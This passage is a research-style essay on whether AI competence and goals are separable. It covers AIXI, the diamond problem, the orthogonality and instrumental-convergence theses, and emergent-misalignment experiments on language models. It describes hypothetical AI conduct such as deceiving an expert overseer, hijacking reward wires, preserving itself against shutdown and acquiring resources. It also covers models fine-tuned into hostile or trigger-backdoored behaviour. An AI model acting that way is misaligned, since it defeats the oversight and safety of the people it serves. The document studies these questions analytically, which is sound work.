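Unbounded analysis, which studies what programs would do on computers far too large to build, can expose a missing step of this kind. A programmer might plan a chess program around a module that returns the "ideal goodness" of each move, and notice the gap only when trying to write the module. Shannon's exhaustive search fills that gap for chess, but nobody has found a way to write the module a diamond maximiser needs, one that counts the diamonds in an arbitrary program.

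Researchers who use this method make the stronger claim that nobody yet knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI, even on an unlimited computer. This doesn't imply that no such program exists. The diamond problem supports the claim by showing that even a goal with an agreed physical definition is hard to specify. Benevolence would be hard to specify for the same reason, and people would also have to agree on what it means.

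People often reply, probably correctly, that nobody needs to write the definition of diamond by hand, because a capable learner could acquire the concept from human data. People learn to recognise diamonds without a theory of carbon, and language models trained on human text can explain how diamonds differ from glass. AIXI would presumably do at least as well, given enough text and photographs, since the distinction helps to predict what people write.

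But the learned concept would be somewhere inside AIXI's programs, and the designer would still have to find it and connect it to the utility function. The designer could avoid this by having AIXI predict how an expert would answer "How much diamond is there?" and maximise that answer, but AIXI could then raise its score by deceiving the expert.

Another option is to train a separate test for diamond on labelled examples, but a strong search will find the test's mistakes. Suppose the test wrongly accepts one in a million structures that aren't diamond. An agent that considers a billion non-diamond structures will find about 1,000 that pass. If any of these is easier to make than diamond, the agent will make that instead. A weaker agent that considered only a few hundred designs would probably never find one, so the same test could work well for years and then fail when used with a more capable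 agent.

Training on human data may also produce goals without anyone locating a concept. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates the utilities that language models assign to different outcomes, then asks open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models chose the outcome with their highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, and the share grew with model size. This suggests that larger models act more consistently on preferences they acquired in training. It doesn't show that developers can choose those preferences in advance. A developer who wanted a diamond maximiser would have to do so, then check that the model valued diamond itself and not whatever people had labelled as diamond in the training data.

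## The argument from AIXI that competence and goals are separate

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we can't count on a sufficiently capable system to work out for itself what is worth doing, which makes the choice of its goals more important. His orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so a machine could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

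Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers expect more of a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still plan flawlessly around his preference, which is all the thesis requires.

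The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, learning more about the world changes how an agent pursues its final goals but not the goals themselves. Bostrom doesn't rely on this view, because even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire them, or its mind might be too alien to have beliefs and desires in our sense.

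Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that the combinations are possible, not equally easy to build. He thinks a superintelligence that only calculates digits of π would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Hutter accepts the thesis too. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), written with Tom Everitt and Gary Lea, he warns that good goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter.

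### Different ends, similar means

Agents with different final goals may behave alike much of the time. Suppose one machine makes paperclips, another calculates digits of π and a third counts grains of sand, and each has 100 days. Each could spend the first ten days building equipment that doubles its speed. It would then do 180 days' work in the remaining 90, so all three should build the equipment. None should build it if they have fewer than 20 days in total, because they would get less done than by starting work immediately.

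Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, generalises tendencies that Omohundro (2008) described in self-improving systems. Bostrom lists five means that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to acquire resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then count them again to be sure. Each recount is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has no better use for its resources, it will keep counting and acquiring more resources.

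Philosophers disagree about how many of these means are convergent. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. He found a bias towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open, but not towards the other means on Bostrom's list. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading attempts to prove that artificial agents will seek power.

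### Armstrong's argument

Bostrom argued only briefly for the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, gives a longer argument that starts from AIXI:

1. We can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal. The agent receives a reward when it brings about what the goal requires and nothing when it doesn't.
2. AIXI is the best possible reward maximiser, and it works with whatever signal we supply. In theory, therefore, the highest level of competence can go with any measurable goal.
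3. AIXI can't exist in our world. But we can imagine a similar agent with unlimited resources and some goal G, whose task is to design an AI that could exist here and would achieve G.
4. This designer would produce the most effective feasible agent for G. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because a design that works in our world would work whoever found it.
5. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore claim that, for some goal G, no effective agent can exist in our world. It would follow that a rich society with a million years to build one must fail, and that no kind of training or evolution could produce one.

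The two-button agent illustrates the second step. It gave left a value of 9/11 and right a value of 2/11. Suppose we reverse the rewards, so that every press that earned 1 now earns 0 and every press that earned 0 now earns 1. If this adds the same number of bits to all three programs, their probabilities stay the same. Left is then worth 2/11 and right 9/11, so the same calculation makes the agent press the other button, with no change in its ability to learn or plan.

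If no effective agent for G fits into our world, even an imaginary designer with unlimited abilities can find only an ineffective one. The thought experiment shows how much a critic has to deny, but it doesn't show that the critic is wrong. Armstrong acknowledges that his results don't prove the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

Armstrong gives a more direct reason by imagining an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect it to an AI of human-level intelligence with goal G. The second AI asks what each possible action would lead to and takes the one that best achieves G. He concludes that the combination is a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that we could build an oracle. Denying this would be strange, because any superintelligence has to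 predict the results of its actions, and a prediction about paperclips is useful whether an agent wants more of them or fewer.

The combination might be less capable than Armstrong suggests if the oracle only evaluates plans that the other AI proposes. A million questions would cover every plan of about 20 bits, and a good plan for building a factory is far longer. To be as capable as the oracle, the human-level AI would need to be able to ask which plan would produce the most paperclips. An oracle that could answer this would already have to be able to search for plans towards a goal that someone else supplied, which is very close to what the thesis claims is possible.

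Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail for superintelligences that people design. Under incompleteness, none of them could have goals from certain large categories. Under convergence, all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range people have now. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis. Convergence is much harder to believe, because it would have to happen even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong also asks why failed attempts to give an AI a particular goal should all lead to the same few goals instead of many different ones.

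### What AIXI wants

The claim that AIXI can have any measurable goal is doubtful because AIXI always pursues reward. Suppose AIXI controls two robots, one rewarded for delivering parcels and the other for destroying them. If both can connect their reward wires to a battery, as described earlier, they will do so and then guard the wires. The robots end up behaving alike even though their designers assigned them opposite goals.

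By Armstrong's own informal definition, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The two robots therefore have the same goal, a high signal, and deliver or destroy parcels only as a means to it. The imaginary designer likewise has no reason to design an AI that makes diamonds if its only goal is a reward signal meant to measure diamonds and it can gain control of that signal.

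The argument works better for an agent with a utility function. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* discusses advanced AIs whose utility functions assign value to states of affairs. It explicitly excludes reward maximisers because they may hijack their rewards. Omohundro similarly expected almost all self-improving systems to guard their utility measurement against corruption.

Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI can maximise any continuous utility function of its history, so it can also maximise the negative of that function. This restores the separation for every goal that can be written in this form, but it doesn't solve the diamond problem. Armstrong sets this difficulty aside in a footnote, noting that measuring a goal raises subtle problems.

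He also offers an alternative to AIXI that largely avoids the problem. A supercomputer outside our universe uses the laws of physics to calculate the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. The designer already knows how the supercomputer represents carbon atoms, so a rule for counting diamonds only has to work on that representation. The supercomputer is as impossible as AIXI, but it's a better example of a competent agent with a goal about the world. Competence and goals can be separate in principle even if nobody can yet write the goal they want.

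### Goals that depend on intelligence or on other agents

Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient can't achieve that goal while staying highly efficient. A goal can also be too complicated to use, for example if describing it takes five planets' worth of material or checking it takes 20 years each time. He therefore defends a narrower thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to manage.

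Other agents can also make some combinations of competence and goals unstable. Suppose a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser, can read its code, and demands that it change its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will make and maintain 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. The maximiser should agree, because giving up its goal leads to more paperclips.

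This example comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) analyse similar cases and suggest that agents in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one that influences other agents favourably. They distinguish a strong thesis, that more or less any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, that each combination is possible in some environment. Their examples count only against the strong thesis, but Armstrong's argument needs only the weak one, because a paperclip maximiser that nobody threatens can keep its goal.

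In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström examines four problems for Bostrom's two theses and finds the problems "far from conclusive". Three are the self-contradiction in goals such as wanting to be less intelligent, the possibility of objective moral truths, and the messiness of human motivation. The fourth comes from Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which argues that safeguarding human values may be even harder than it seems because, to a physicist, everything is just an arrangement of elementary particles. This resembles the diamond problem.

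### Could moral truths change an agent's goals?

Some philosophers think there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants. If there are, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and stop. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström points out that this requires that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls the combination a tall order. If each claim independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5%.

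AIXI is a useful test of the third claim. It could learn a great deal about morality, since this would help it predict what people say and do, but its formula would still rank actions by expected reward, whatever it came to believe. A moral realist might reply that AIXI would only be predicting people's words, without understanding that an action is wrong. But if AIXI can be supremely competent without such understanding, competence doesn't depend on it. Bostrom makes the same reply more generally, arguing that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts.

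In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that this reply relies on a narrow sense of "intelligence". They accept that what they call instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving given goals, can go with any goal. But people who warn of superintelligence usually describe it as exceeding humans in almost every domain. Humans can think about their goals and revise them, so an agent with more of this general intelligence should be able to do the same.

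Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent system that plays Go. It works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They see no good reason why a system capable of these thoughts shouldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to an army general who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

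They also note that AIXI can't revise its reward function, which suggests an answer to their question. AIXI can look beyond a Go board to power supplies, opponents and bank robberies if they affect its reward, and it can abandon any of its plans. Likewise, the general can give up a battle because her goal is still to win the war. The line between what AIXI can and can't revise isn't arbitrary, because its formula varies the plans and compares them by their sum of rewards.

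AIXI can't rewrite its own code, but a more realistic AI might. Häggström argues that such an AI would still rarely change its final goal. If a paperclip maximiser asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard of "better", and its current standard is the number of paperclips. If keeping its goal leads to a million more paperclips and switching leads to none, it will keep the goal. Similarly, the Go player could understand the claim that killing everyone has negative utility and still reject it, because it measures utility by the number of games won.

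Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what the critics question. He also mentions Armstrong's suggestion to him that superintelligent agents might be able to settle on only a limited number of goals, rather than being free to hold any goal or all converging on a single one. Designers would then have to start an agent close enough to a good goal.

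### When a goal can't be swapped cleanly

Some critics take a middle position, arguing that goals change as agents become more intelligent but don't all converge. One reason is de Blanc's problem of translating a goal into a new model of the world. If no translation is perfect, learning more about physics will also change what the agent pursues.

Another reason is that you can't always tell from an agent's behaviour how much is due to its beliefs and how much to its goals. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and cares four times as much about staying dry in the rain as about having free hands in the sun. Another puts the chance of rain at 80% and cares about both equally. For the first, taking an umbrella is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 and leaving it at home is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For the second, the values are 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is 4 to 1 in both cases, so both take the umbrella,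 and an observer couldn't tell from this choice which of them cares more about staying dry.

The same ambiguity affects AIXI. With the dogmatic prior described earlier, it presses the left button forever because it expects punishment for pressing the right one. An AIXI with an ordinary prior would do the same if each press of the left button earned a reward. We have to treat AIXI's prior as part of its competence and its reward as its goal to call it equally competent for every goal, although either can determine what it does.

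This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, since agents with very different goals could still exist. It counts more heavily against some people's stronger claim that an intelligent agent with a strange goal is no harder to create than one with an ordinary goal, apart from the difficulty of calculating how to achieve the goal.

Chess illustrates why limited computation matters to this argument. We could make Shannon's exhaustive search try to get itself checkmated just by swapping the scores for winning and losing. The tree would stay the same size, and the search would play perfectly for the new goal. A program like AlphaZero instead learns which moves and positions tend to lead to victory. Its knowledge of the rules would still be useful for the new goal, but many of its learned judgements would not, and it would need new training, because forcing an unwilling opponent to deliver checkmate takes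 different skills.

Competence and goals are therefore easiest to separate in agents that search exhaustively, and harder to separate in agents that save computation by learning what tends to work for a particular goal. An agent with the opposite goal could exist in either case, but in the second, a designer can't produce it just by changing one number.

### Possible agents and likely agents

Knowing that a die has a six on one face doesn't tell us how often it will land on six. AIXI similarly shows at most that certain combinations of competence and goals are possible, not how often real methods would produce them. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that discussions of AI risk often run together three claims:

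- An intelligent AI won't necessarily be friendly to humans.
- There is a substantial chance that it will be unfriendly, so caution is wise until we can be very confident that it won't be.
- We should expect almost no relationship between an AI's intelligence and its motivations.

Cooper considers the first claim reasonable, the second plausible but in need of its own argument, and the third hard to defend. He worries that evidence for the first makes people too confident in the others. Armstrong's argument supports only the first. Cooper thinks designers will aim at a small part of the space of possible goals, but they have to work on the goals as well as the intelligence, because high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

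To predict an actual AI's goals, we need to know how it came about. Bostrom suggests that a competent designer might succeed in giving it the intended goals, or that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motivations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises an objection that also depends on how intelligence arises. It argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and it therefore calls paperclip-maximiser scenarios highly unrealistic.

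That is a good reason to expect evolved animals to care about food or safety, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which has no evolutionary history. It also allows much variation among evolved minds. Armstrong points out that humans include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and he thinks we could give a human-level AI any goal that some human has had. The objection may apply better to AI systems that learn from human writing, because they could acquire human values along with human skills.

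### Experiments on language models

Language models let researchers test how easily goals can vary independently of competence in systems that people actually build. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user wasn't told about. They then asked the new model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as praising mass killing or recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

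A comparison group suggests that the insecure code alone didn't cause the hostile answers. A model trained on examples where users requested insecure code for a security class learned to write the same kind of code but gave hardly any hostile answers. Another model wrote insecure code and gave hostile answers only when the request contained a certain trigger, so the same learned weights produced two very different kinds of behaviour.

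These results are fairly good evidence that a model's apparent goals can change a lot while its competence changes little. The test is imperfect because the additional training may also have altered the model's abilities. And output expressing a wish to rule the world doesn't show that the model would pursue this over many steps. The experiments also support critics who doubt that we can adjust goals independently, since training on a narrow programming task changed the model's answers to questions about almost everything else.

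*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Misalignment appeared across this range of sizes. Some models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent. If size is a rough measure of competence, this comes closer to showing that the same bad tendency can occur at very different levels of competence. The results don't measure how effectively a model of each size could act on that tendency.

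*Utility Engineering* found that among ordinary models, the more capable ones had more similar preferences, so goals and competence changed together. This similarity may reflect how companies train large models rather than a tendency for intelligence itself to lead to particular goals. The models had learned from similar text, and their developers had trained them to behave in similar ways. In the same research, training a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly changed its preferences.

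*Value Portrait* (2025) compared the values expressed by 44 language models. Most prioritized benevolence, security and self-direction. Larger models distinguished more sharply between values, while smaller ones gave similar scores to all of them. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which reason step by step before answering, scored significantly higher on benevolence than the average of the other GPT models. The comparison can't show that better reasoning caused the difference, because OpenAI also trained these models differently.

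*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) removes this difficulty by testing the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. It places each model's values on a map alongside those of human respondents to the World Values Survey. In four early models from Alibaba's Qwen family, reasoning before answering reduced a distance score by 0.7 to 3.5 points and shifted an angle by about 12 degrees. The weights stayed the same, so a model that thinks for longer can express different values without new training. This fits the view that reasoning and values are entangled in language models, though the models could also have interpreted the survey questions differently, with no change in what they would pursue.
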